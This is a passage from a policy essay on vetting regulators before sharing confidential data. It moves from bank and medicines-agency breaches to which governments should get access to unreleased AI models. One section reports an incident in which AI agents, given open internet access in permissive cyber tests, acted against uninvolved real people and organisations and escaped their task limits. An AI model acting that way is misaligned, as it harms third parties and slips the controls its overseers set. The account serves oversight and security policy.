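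FDA had certified the EMA's ability to protect trade secrets three years before the breach. There is no public sign that FDA suspended or reviewed the certification afterward, though it may have done so privately. If it didn't, that may still have been the right decision, because a breach of one application doesn't show that the systems holding factory inspection reports were unsafe. But FDA would have needed to find out which systems held its own files before relying on that reasoning.

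### The US bank supervisor

From May 2023 to February 2025, an intruder used an administrative account to read staff emails at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises many of the country's largest banks. The intruder got into more than 100 email accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, including those of senior officials and international banking supervisors, Banking Dive reported. The intruder could also have read any emails that foreign supervisors had sent to those officials.

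Microsoft, which hosted the email system, noticed the unusual activity and warned the OCC on 11 February 2025. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported that a "limited number" of accounts were affected and that there was no sign of impact on the financial sector. In April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The OCC (2025) then told bank chief executives that the stolen emails contained information that banks had provided for supervision, and that it was still working out how much highly sensitive information the intruder had obtained.

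After a major breach at the OCC, JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic sharing with the agency, and Banking Dive relayed a report that Bank of America had done the same. Banks regularly give the OCC reports on weaknesses in their own computer systems, and a hacker could use these reports to attack them. Some banks learned the extent of the breach only from the press, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025).

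Citigroup kept sharing information with the OCC. It was under a consent order, which meant tighter OCC oversight than other banks had, and a source told Banking Dive that the bank had not usually emailed classified information to the agency anyway.

The banks could change how they shared information with the OCC, but they could not refuse to share it while the OCC supervised them. OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access to bank information. They could read files there, as foreign scientists sometimes read FDA files at FDA, so supervision continued while the banks distrusted the OCC's computers.

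The OCC disabled the account, reset the credentials for its Microsoft systems and asked two security companies, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, to review the separate systems that banks use to send it files. It promised to share their findings with the banks. The banks do not appear to have announced when they resumed normal sharing, or whether the reviews persuaded them.

### Would vetting have caught the weaknesses?

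A simple inspection could probably have found the problem at the OCC. The administrative account reportedly lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) points out that the OCC had itself urged banks to use it. An inspector could have asked for a list of administrative accounts and the login method for each.

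Other kinds of vetting would have missed the weakness. It had nothing to do with American secrecy law, and the OCC's description of its security was reassuring. In July 2024, after the intruder had been reading emails for over a year, the OCC reported that it ran a "comprehensive information security and cyber protection program", according to The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach*. The OCC also regularly hired or assigned people to test some of its systems by trying to break in, so a sender that asked about such tests would have received an honest and encouraging answer.

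American Banker's *OCC falls victim to major cybersecurity breach* reported that the OCC's acting head later blamed the breach on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any "missed internal findings". If such findings existed, a sender might have learned more by asking for the OCC's unresolved audit findings than by running a new inspection.

Bulgaria is a harder case for supporters of vetting because it had to pass a security assessment before other countries sent it data. The public accounts don't show whether the assessors missed the flaw or it appeared later. Assessors who followed foreign bank data through the agency might not have thought to examine a service for VAT refunds. They would have needed to ask which other services could reach the same databases, and preferably have someone try to break in through them.

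The EMA does not appear to have described the flaw that led to its breach, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether vetting would have prevented the breach. The EMA's published promises to FDA would not have revealed a technical weakness.

Repeated assessments limit how long a new weakness can go undetected. If a weakness is equally likely to appear at any time and assessors always find it on their next visit, it will go undetected for an average of 18 months with visits every three years, or six months with yearly visits. If the counterpart is certified only once, the sender might not learn of a later weakness until a hacker uses it.

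Even yearly visits would usually be too slow to interrupt an attack like Bulgaria's, where the hacker had the data for 16 days before anyone knew. Assessors could have helped only by finding the flaw before the attack. To detect an intruder during an attack, the counterpart needs to monitor its own systems every day, which is why the tax assessments also cover logging and alerts. A sender with little money could combine a thorough first assessment with a yearly request for a few records, such as the current list of administrative accounts.

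### The risk of having many recipients

Even if each counterpart is fairly safe, the risk of a leak grows as a regulator sends the same file to more of them. Suppose a regulator sends one trade secret to ten foreign authorities, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. Assume also that the risks are independent, so a leak at one authority doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. The 2% figure is illustrative, not an estimate from past breaches.

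Each authority has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a leak. The chance that all of them do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each authority and year. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)**

If each of *n* authorities has an independent yearly chance *p* of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). For ten authorities, each with a 2% yearly chance, this gives 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, in one year, and 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, over five years.

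| Number of recipients | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |

Real authorities often share weaknesses, so their risks aren't independent. In 2023, criminals used a flaw in one file-transfer program, MOVEit, to compromise more than 2,700 organisations. Suppose all ten authorities store the trade secret in the same program, and it can leak only through a flaw that exposes all of them at once. If that has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is only about 10%, but any leak would affect all ten authorities.

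If ten authorities would either all leak together or not leak at all, a trade secret shared with them may be safer than if their risks were independent, because one leak can destroy its value and nine more add little harm. A bank supervisor that has sent a different file to each authority could be much worse off, because every file would leak in the same week and staff would have to deal with ten incidents at once.

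The calculation also depends on the sender's 2% estimate being correct. If the sender used the same flawed checklist for all ten authorities, it may have underestimated the risk for every one of them. If the true risk were 5% a year for each authority, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% in a year and 92% over five years.

A sender gains most from finding its weakest recipient. Suppose nine authorities each have a 1% chance of a leak in a given year and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%, but leaving out the weak authority cuts it to under 9%. Letting that authority's staff read the file on the sender's premises could have the same effect, if it removed the risk that authority adds.

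### Why suspensions usually end

Authorities that suspend a counterpart often expect to start sharing again. The Egmont Group readmitted Nigeria's financial intelligence unit after 14 months, and Colombia's unit regained access to the group's network after about two years.

The rules can make it easier to suspend an exchange than to end it. Under the arrangement between the American and Bulgarian tax authorities, either side can suspend exchanges immediately if, after consulting its counterpart, it finds that the counterpart has broken the confidentiality rules. The suspension lasts until the counterpart shows, in a way that both sides accept, that it did nothing wrong or has fixed the problem. Ending the arrangement takes 12 months' notice, and information already exchanged must stay confidential afterward.

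Senders have practical reasons to resume sharing. Bulgaria kept sending account data to Switzerland while receiving none, but it would have had little reason to accept that forever. Permanently withholding data from Bulgaria would also have helped Bulgarian tax evaders with money abroad. In drug regulation, FDA would have to inspect more European factories itself if it could no longer exchange full reports with its European counterparts.

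A counterpart that knows this will worry less about losing access for good. It may delay spending on security, especially if it expects to lose only a few months of files after a leak. The threat is weaker still when the sender depends on the counterpart. A company seeking approval for a vaccine could hardly boycott the EMA, and a bank that the OCC supervises can't simply stop dealing with it.

Threatening permanent exclusion could do more harm than good because FDA depends on counterparts to report their own leaks. An official who expected to lose access to FDA's files forever would have a strong reason to hide a leak, but might report it promptly if the result were a short suspension and help with repairs. Senders are also more likely to carry out a threat that does less harm to their own work, as Belgium and Germany did within weeks of learning about the Bulgarian breach.

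A temporary suspension can still be damaging if the counterpart doesn't control when it ends. The suspension of Bulgaria was a serious threat because the Global Forum's experts, not the Bulgarian tax agency, had to be satisfied with the repairs. The OCC, by contrast, judged its own repairs after a vulnerability in BankNet, one of the systems that banks use to send it files. In an undated notice, the OCC said it was bringing the system back online because it was confident in the investigation and the fixes.

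FDA could make its suspensions more convincing by deciding in advance what evidence it would need to resume sharing, and by asking someone who doesn't depend on the counterpart's files to review that evidence. It could also exempt urgent safety warnings from a suspension. Its guide makes no such exception, so an official who stopped sharing all non-public information after a leak might also withhold details that a foreign regulator needed to trace a contaminated medicine.

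## How the checks would sort governments that want access to AI models

When a foreign government asks to test an unreleased AI model, the developer has to judge whether that government can protect confidential information, much as FDA does before sharing an inspection report. The testers may learn how the company built the model, what harm it could help someone do, and which of its safeguards fail. Several governments have set up AI institutes to do this testing. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from the leading American companies before their release.

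The developer owns and sends the information, so it can usually refuse to share it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In 2026, however, the US government began deciding who could use the most advanced American models, so developers' goodwill was no longer enough to secure access.

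### How the United States decided access in 2026

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order on Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Officials worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse powerful models. In July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

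Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons that a senior official gave Politico. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official described going first as the government's policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)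 gives the same security reason but also relies on Politico, so the two accounts share one source.

Neither reason concerns the UK's ability to protect information, so passing every check in the previous sections would not have changed the answer. If a new model can find flaws in American government software, US agencies would want to fix those flaws before anyone else uses the model, however careful the British testers are.

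The request had been public for 17 days when the Telegraph reported, on 11 October, that the Trump administration had reversed it. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The administration did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that American officials inspected the institute or read British secrecy law before they changed their minds.

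The official described a rule for all new models, and no reported reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 mentions the institute's serious security incident. The timing could still make a reader suspect a connection. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and did not resume most of its testing until about the end of September. Anthropic withheld the model during that period, and access returned soon afterwards. The date of the White House's first request is also unclear, since Anthropic had already withheld the model two weeks before Politico's story.

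By mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were arguing that the institute could no longer take early access for granted. A developer or foreign government can find out whether the institute still gets early access by asking it which American models it has tested before release since October. The newspaper reports establish that the White House allowed testing to resume, but not that any company has handed over a particular model.

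### What the EU's AI Act requires of a recipient

The EU has written a confidentiality test into its AI Act, the law that regulates AI systems sold in Europe. European authorities will collect confidential files from developers under this law, and Article 78 governs what they may do with them. According to *AI Act Documents*, paragraph 5 lets the European Commission and EU countries send confidential information abroad if:

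- the exchange is necessary
- it follows the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a regulatory authority of a country outside the EU
- the sender has a confidentiality arrangement with that authority, "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

The last condition requires a signed promise and a judgement that the promise is good enough, but the paragraph doesn't list any evidence that would show this. "Adequate" may be as strict as the "equivalent" that EU banking law demands, though it sounds weaker. In a 2015 case about personal data, the EU's top court read "adequate" protection as protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own. A court might read Article 78 the same way, or might decide that company files need less protection than personal data.

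*Article 78 Confidentiality* also requires European authorities to ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing a system's risk and using their legal powers, and to protect that data with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists what this confidentiality should protect, including trade secrets, national security and classified information. An authority can't leak a model's source code if it never asks for it, so the limit on requests is probably as useful as the cybersecurity rule.

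The words "regulatory authority" create a problem for AI institutes, many of which test models without regulating anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A strict reading of paragraph 5 could therefore bar the Commission from sending it a confidential file, even if its security were excellent.

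A more generous reading is possible because the institute is part of a government and its findings inform public policy. The Commission could also send the file to a British regulator under an arrangement that lets the regulator consult the institute. But the Commission would then have to vet two bodies, and the regulator would be disclosing the information onward. The EU has been revising parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, so the wording of Article 78 may have changed and is worth checking.

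Article 78 controls only what European authorities pass on, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from giving the British institute a model directly. But the Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, so a company that sells in Europe may have to give the Commission access even if it doubts that the Commission's computers are secure.

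### What kind of body would receive the model

The name "AI institute" covers several kinds of organisation. The table below compares eight governments. A blank cell means a developer still has to ask the government that question. It isn't evidence that the government has no answer.

| Government | AI institute | Can the public request official records? | A favourable finding about another agency |
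|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, a directorate of a ministry | Yes | The EBA listed two financial regulators; FDA certified the veterinary medicines agency |
| EU | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Yes | FDA certified the medicines agency and the Commission's health department |
| Japan | Set up in 2024 inside a government technology agency | Yes | The EBA listed two financial authorities; FDA certified the PMDA |
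| South Korea | Set up in 2024 inside a state-funded research institute | Yes | The EBA lists it as equivalent for bank secrecy |
| Singapore | Set up in 2024 at a university research centre | No general right | The financial regulator signed IOSCO's memorandum |
| Kenya | | Yes | The securities regulator signed IOSCO's enhanced memorandum |
| United Arab Emirates | | | The EBA listed the regulator of a free zone in Abu Dhabi |
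| China | A network of existing research bodies, launched in 2025 | Yes, with wide exceptions | The EBA listed the banking regulator |

An institute's legal form affects who has to keep its secrets. British civil servants work under government secrecy rules from their first day. A university centre may employ academics, visiting fellows and doctoral students, whose careers depend on publishing their findings. A secrecy law that covers "officials" might not cover them, a gap the EBA's principles warn about. The university could close this gap with individual contracts, and a developer should ask to see one.

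If one Chinese laboratory in a network signed a confidentiality agreement, the agreement might not bind the others, and the developer would have to ask which laboratory's computers would hold the files. The same would apply to any government that spread its testing across several universities.

A sender also has to know which minister is in charge. The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October 2026, the institute and a department for digital and cultural matters jointly issued a press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministries often sign press releases together, so this may not mean that the institute has moved. But if it has, its email, building passes and contractors may be changing, and departing staff from the old ministry may still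 have access.

Records laws deserve as much attention here as in banking. Suppose a British journalist asks for every message between the institute and OpenAI about an unreleased model. British law has exemptions for commercial interests and for information supplied in confidence, but a regulator or tribunal may have to decide whether they apply. The developer could ask the institute for promises like those in the CFTC's model arrangement. The question would barely arise in Singapore, although outsiders there would also find it harder to discover a leak.

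### Why findings about other agencies prove little

All eight governments have at least one favourable finding, which suggests that such findings can't do much to distinguish between them. The EBA lists China's and Britain's banking regulators together with the same one-word verdict, yet very few American officials would treat the two countries' AI institutes alike.

The findings also concern different laws, people and computers from those involved in the AI Security Institute's work. The EBA asked whether banking law protects what examiners learn about banks. That law probably doesn't mention AI models, so it gives a tester at the Institute no protection and imposes no duty on them. FDA certified Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate, which had long experience of companies' manufacturing secrets. The AI Security Institute began work in 2023 and has its own staff and servers.

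The Emirati finding is the least applicable to governments that want access to AI models, because it covers only a free zone and not the rules that bind most of the country's public bodies.

IOSCO's memorandum is even weaker evidence, because its checks mainly test powers to obtain information. Kenya's acceptance is therefore little evidence that a Kenyan AI institute could stop a skilled hacker.

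A breach at one agency is also poor evidence about the security of another in the same government. In late November 2026, hackers attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence of AI assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A developer shouldn't lower its assessment of the AI Security Institute because of this attack unless the institute and the ministry share systems. Likewise, the drive that Japan's drug agency lost in September is no evidence about Japan's AI institute, nor is the theft of vaccine files from the European Medicines Agency evidence about the AI Office.

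Findings about other agencies are still worth a few hours of reading. A developer can use an EBA entry to see which secrecy statutes and court rules to look up, and some of those, such as a penal code, may apply to every official in the country. If FDA has certified an agency, that agency's staff could explain what FDA asked them. The developer would also have good reason to worry if an assessor had found one ministry's data centre insecure and the AI institute used the same one.

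### What the British institute has shown about itself

The UK is unusual because its institute has published direct evidence about its own security, most of it after something went wrong.

The AI Security Institute tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks by giving it a hacking task under deliberately permissive conditions, such as open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran one such task 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later.

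A developer could find this report reassuring because the institute's own staff caught the problem, stopped it quickly and told the public, which is better than the US bank supervisor did when its emails were stolen. But the institute also let a powerful model use the open internet without controls strong enough to keep it to its task. The hour is counted from when the team discovered the transfers, so it leaves out the time the agents had been working before then.

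The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and rethink how it designs the tests and the systems that host them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three changes by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. The paper describes this work as a first phase.

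These repairs mostly keep an AI agent from escaping, but a developer also needs to know whether they would prevent theft. A system that detects strange outgoing data could catch a spy copying files as well as a misbehaving agent. But the developer would still have to ask about staff vetting, stolen passwords and who can open a company's test results. It might also ask for a review by someone outside the British government, just as other countries sought an outside review of Bulgaria's tax agency after its breach.

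The National Cyber Security Centre's help raises a question about how a model would be used, because the centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An unreleased model that finds software flaws would help the centre protect British hospitals and would also help GCHQ break into foreign networks. A developer can accept both uses, but it should know which ones it is agreeing to. It could ask the institute to promise to use what it receives only for the agreed purposes, as the CFTC requires of foreign regulators.

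The UK has more to offer in return than most governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, so developers can learn about them before criminals exploit them. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests, which lets other governments run the same tests without designing their own.

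### Sorting the governments twice

A developer with limited time might want to turn all this into a ranking. Suppose it asks four questions:

- **Law:** do secrecy rules protect the developer's information from disclosure?
- **Security:** can the institute keep out thieves and control the model?
- **Use:** does the institute need the model for its own work, or is there a specific reason to fear misuse?
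- **Return:** what does the developer or its government get back?

For each question, a government gets 2 points for direct evidence about the institute, 1 for partial or indirect evidence, and 0 for evidence against it. A blank means the developer doesn't have an answer yet, and adds nothing to the total. To pass every test, a government needs at least 1 point on each. The marks are rough, and are based on the evidence set out above rather than being a judgment of the governments.

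| Government | Law | Security | Use | Return | Total | Passes every test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| EU | 2 | | 2 | | 4 | Unfinished |
| Japan | 1 | | 1 | | 2 | Unfinished |
| South Korea | 1 | | 1 | | 2 | Unfinished |
| Singapore | 1 | | 1 | | 2 | Unfinished |
| Kenya | 1 | | | | 1 | Unfinished |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | | | | 1 | Unfinished |
| China | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | No |

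The EU gets 2 for law because Article 78 applies directly to its AI Office. The others get 1 for law, based on evidence about other agencies. The UK gets only 1 for security because the evidence is mixed and comes from its own institute. Japan, South Korea and Singapore get 1 for use because they created their institutes to work on AI safety, but a developer would still have to ask what each institute plans to do with the model.

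If the developer adds up each government's points, the UK comes first, and Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and China tie for last. If it instead requires a pass on every test, the UK still comes first, but China fails, while Kenya and the Emirates join the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore in the unfinished group.

Kenya's ranking could change because adding up the points counts an unanswered question the same as a bad answer. If Kenya set up a testing institute, showed good evidence of its security and offered to test models in Swahili, it could earn 2 points on each of the last three questions. Its total would rise to 7, ahead of the UK. Its current score is low because a developer has asked it so little, so the score would be a poor reason to refuse access.

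China's case shows the opposite fault. If a Chinese institute proved that it had strict secrecy rules and superb security, and offered valuable research in return, it would earn 2 points on each of those three questions and reach 6, the same as the UK today, despite its zero for use. Good encryption doesn't make up for a risk that the army will use the model, because the army would have permission to read the files. Only the rule that requires a pass on every test prevents high scores on other questions from offsetting that zero.

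China's zero comes from the US government's fear of misuse by military intelligence users, and the reports of that fear contain no evidence about any particular Chinese institute. A Brazilian developer that didn't share the fear might leave the cell blank, which would put China in the unfinished group with Kenya. Because the table can make a political judgement look like a technical one, a developer should record the source of each zero.

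Requiring a pass has its own drawback, because one harsh assessor can exclude a government. It also seems wrong to require a pass on the question about return, which has no bearing on whether a government can keep secrets. If the developer drops that requirement, no government in the table changes group, since every government in the unfinished group also lacks evidence on security. The developer could use the answer later to decide which of the passing governments to work with first.

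A sensible procedure would require a government to pass each of the checks on law, security and use. It would follow up on missing information and would not use the total score to make the decision.

### Matching the evidence to a level of access

A developer can offer a government at least four levels of access to a model, and each exposes the developer to a different loss.

| Level | What the government receives | What could go wrong | Evidence to require first |
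|---|---|---|---|
| Written results | A report of the developer's own tests | A leak reveals the model's weaknesses | Secrecy law, and a signed commitment |
| Supervised testing | Time with the model on the developer's premises | Testers remember or misuse what they saw | The same, plus checks on each tester |
| Remote testing | An account that works from the institute's own offices | A thief uses the account, or an agent escapes | Direct evidence of the institute's security |
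| Model weights | A complete copy of the model | A thief takes the copy, and nobody can get it back | Direct evidence on every test, from a recent inspection |

Some written results are dangerous to share. A report might include the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer can reduce the danger by sending a general description of the weakness to every government that has signed a commitment, and sending the exact wording only to those with proven security. On the evidence above, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore could reasonably receive the description once each has signed. Kenya and the Emirates would first have to name the body that would sign.

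Supervised testing copies FDA's arrangement for visiting scientists, so it suits the unfinished governments, whose security the developer hasn't checked.

The drawback for testers is that the developer can watch what they try, limit their time, and learn which tests to prepare for. Testers with too little access may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they couldn't examine it closely. A fair arrangement would let them bring their own tests, run some of them unobserved, and leave with their conclusions after the developer has checked them only for trade secrets. A government that found these terms too restrictive could still refuse them and say so publicly.

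Remote testing gives an institute more time and privacy, but it moves part of the risk to the institute's building. If testers have asked the developer to switch off some safety filters, as the British institute does, a thief who steals a tester's password can use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. The developer can limit this risk by accepting connections only from particular machines, watching for unusual requests and closing the account after each round of tests.

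The UK is the only government in the table with published evidence relevant to this level, but the July incident is a reason to ask for more evidence before granting it. A developer could reasonably allow remote testing of most abilities now and delay the riskiest cyber tests until someone independent has confirmed the repairs. Other institutes could reach the same level quickly by answering the same questions in private, since they don't have to publish the answers.

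Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. No government in the table has direct evidence on every test, so none would qualify. The UK would still have to show how its secrecy law protects a developer's model and show that its security could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

Even the developers may not meet that standard. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Sharing a model with an equally insecure institute would still add risk, because each extra copy raises the chance of a leak. Irving's remark also gives testers a reason to insist that developers improve their security, since supervised testing is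 only as safe as the premises where it takes place.

Few tests need the weights. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings could do so on the developer's computers, with software that returns results but doesn't allow copying. A government that insists on its own copy should have to explain what it can't do without one.

### Newcomers, poorer states and politics

A new institute can't show a record of protecting confidential information because it has never been given any. If developers share only with institutes that have such a record, no new institute will acquire one, and the British institute will keep its lead only because it started in 2023.

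A developer could follow the approach of the pre-exchange tax assessments by asking how a new institute protects its existing research and having someone try to break in. It could then start with written results, move to supervised visits, and allow remote testing after a year without trouble. A year is short enough that a careless institute might get through it by luck, although an older institute's clean record may also be due to luck.

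A lack of money is harder to overcome. As with tax data, meeting a single security standard would take a larger share of Kenya's budget than of a rich state's, but a lower standard for Kenya would attract thieves. Even if Kenya can't meet the standard, its people will use the same models and face the same scams as people in countries that can.

Supervised testing shifts most of the cost to the developer, which already has to secure its own offices. The institute mainly pays for flights and hotels, and a developer that wants wide international trust could cover those too, as long as it doesn't choose the testers. Several governments could also split the expense of one secure testing centre, but the centre would be an attractive target and they would have to agree on who runs it. Neither arrangement makes access equal, because an institute that sends two people to California for a week will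 learn less than one whose fifty staff can use the model every day.

The events of 2026 support a more cynical view, that political trust will decide which governments get access, whatever the checks find. The White House shut out the institute with the strongest published evidence and then reportedly let it back in, without citing its security either time. This has a precedent in nuclear regulation, where American officials have long judged a whole government before sharing the most sensitive files.

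A government has some good reasons to act this way. A developer can't see intelligence about a foreign state's military plans, and it may have a commercial interest in a quick deal. It was also reasonable for the United States to want to repair its own systems before sharing a model that could attack them, although this protected Americans first and left British testers less time to find problems.

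Even with political permission, a developer still has to choose a level of access, and for that it needs evidence about the recipient government's laws, its security and how it would use the model. The White House's withdrawal of its request did not change how secure the British institute's computers were. A developer that treated the reversal as a clearance would be sending its model to a friendly government without knowing whether a less friendly one could steal it from there.

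The checks also help an excluded government decide what to do next. If a developer denies Japan's institute access because the institute's staff share passwords, Japan can fix the problem in a month. But if the developer denies access because the US government wants to go first, improving security won't help, and Japan should pursue the matter through diplomacy. A developer that refuses access should therefore state separately whether the institute failed a check and whether a government ordered the delay. The official who spoke to Politico in September came close to making this distinction, and the British government responded by lobbying, apparently with success.
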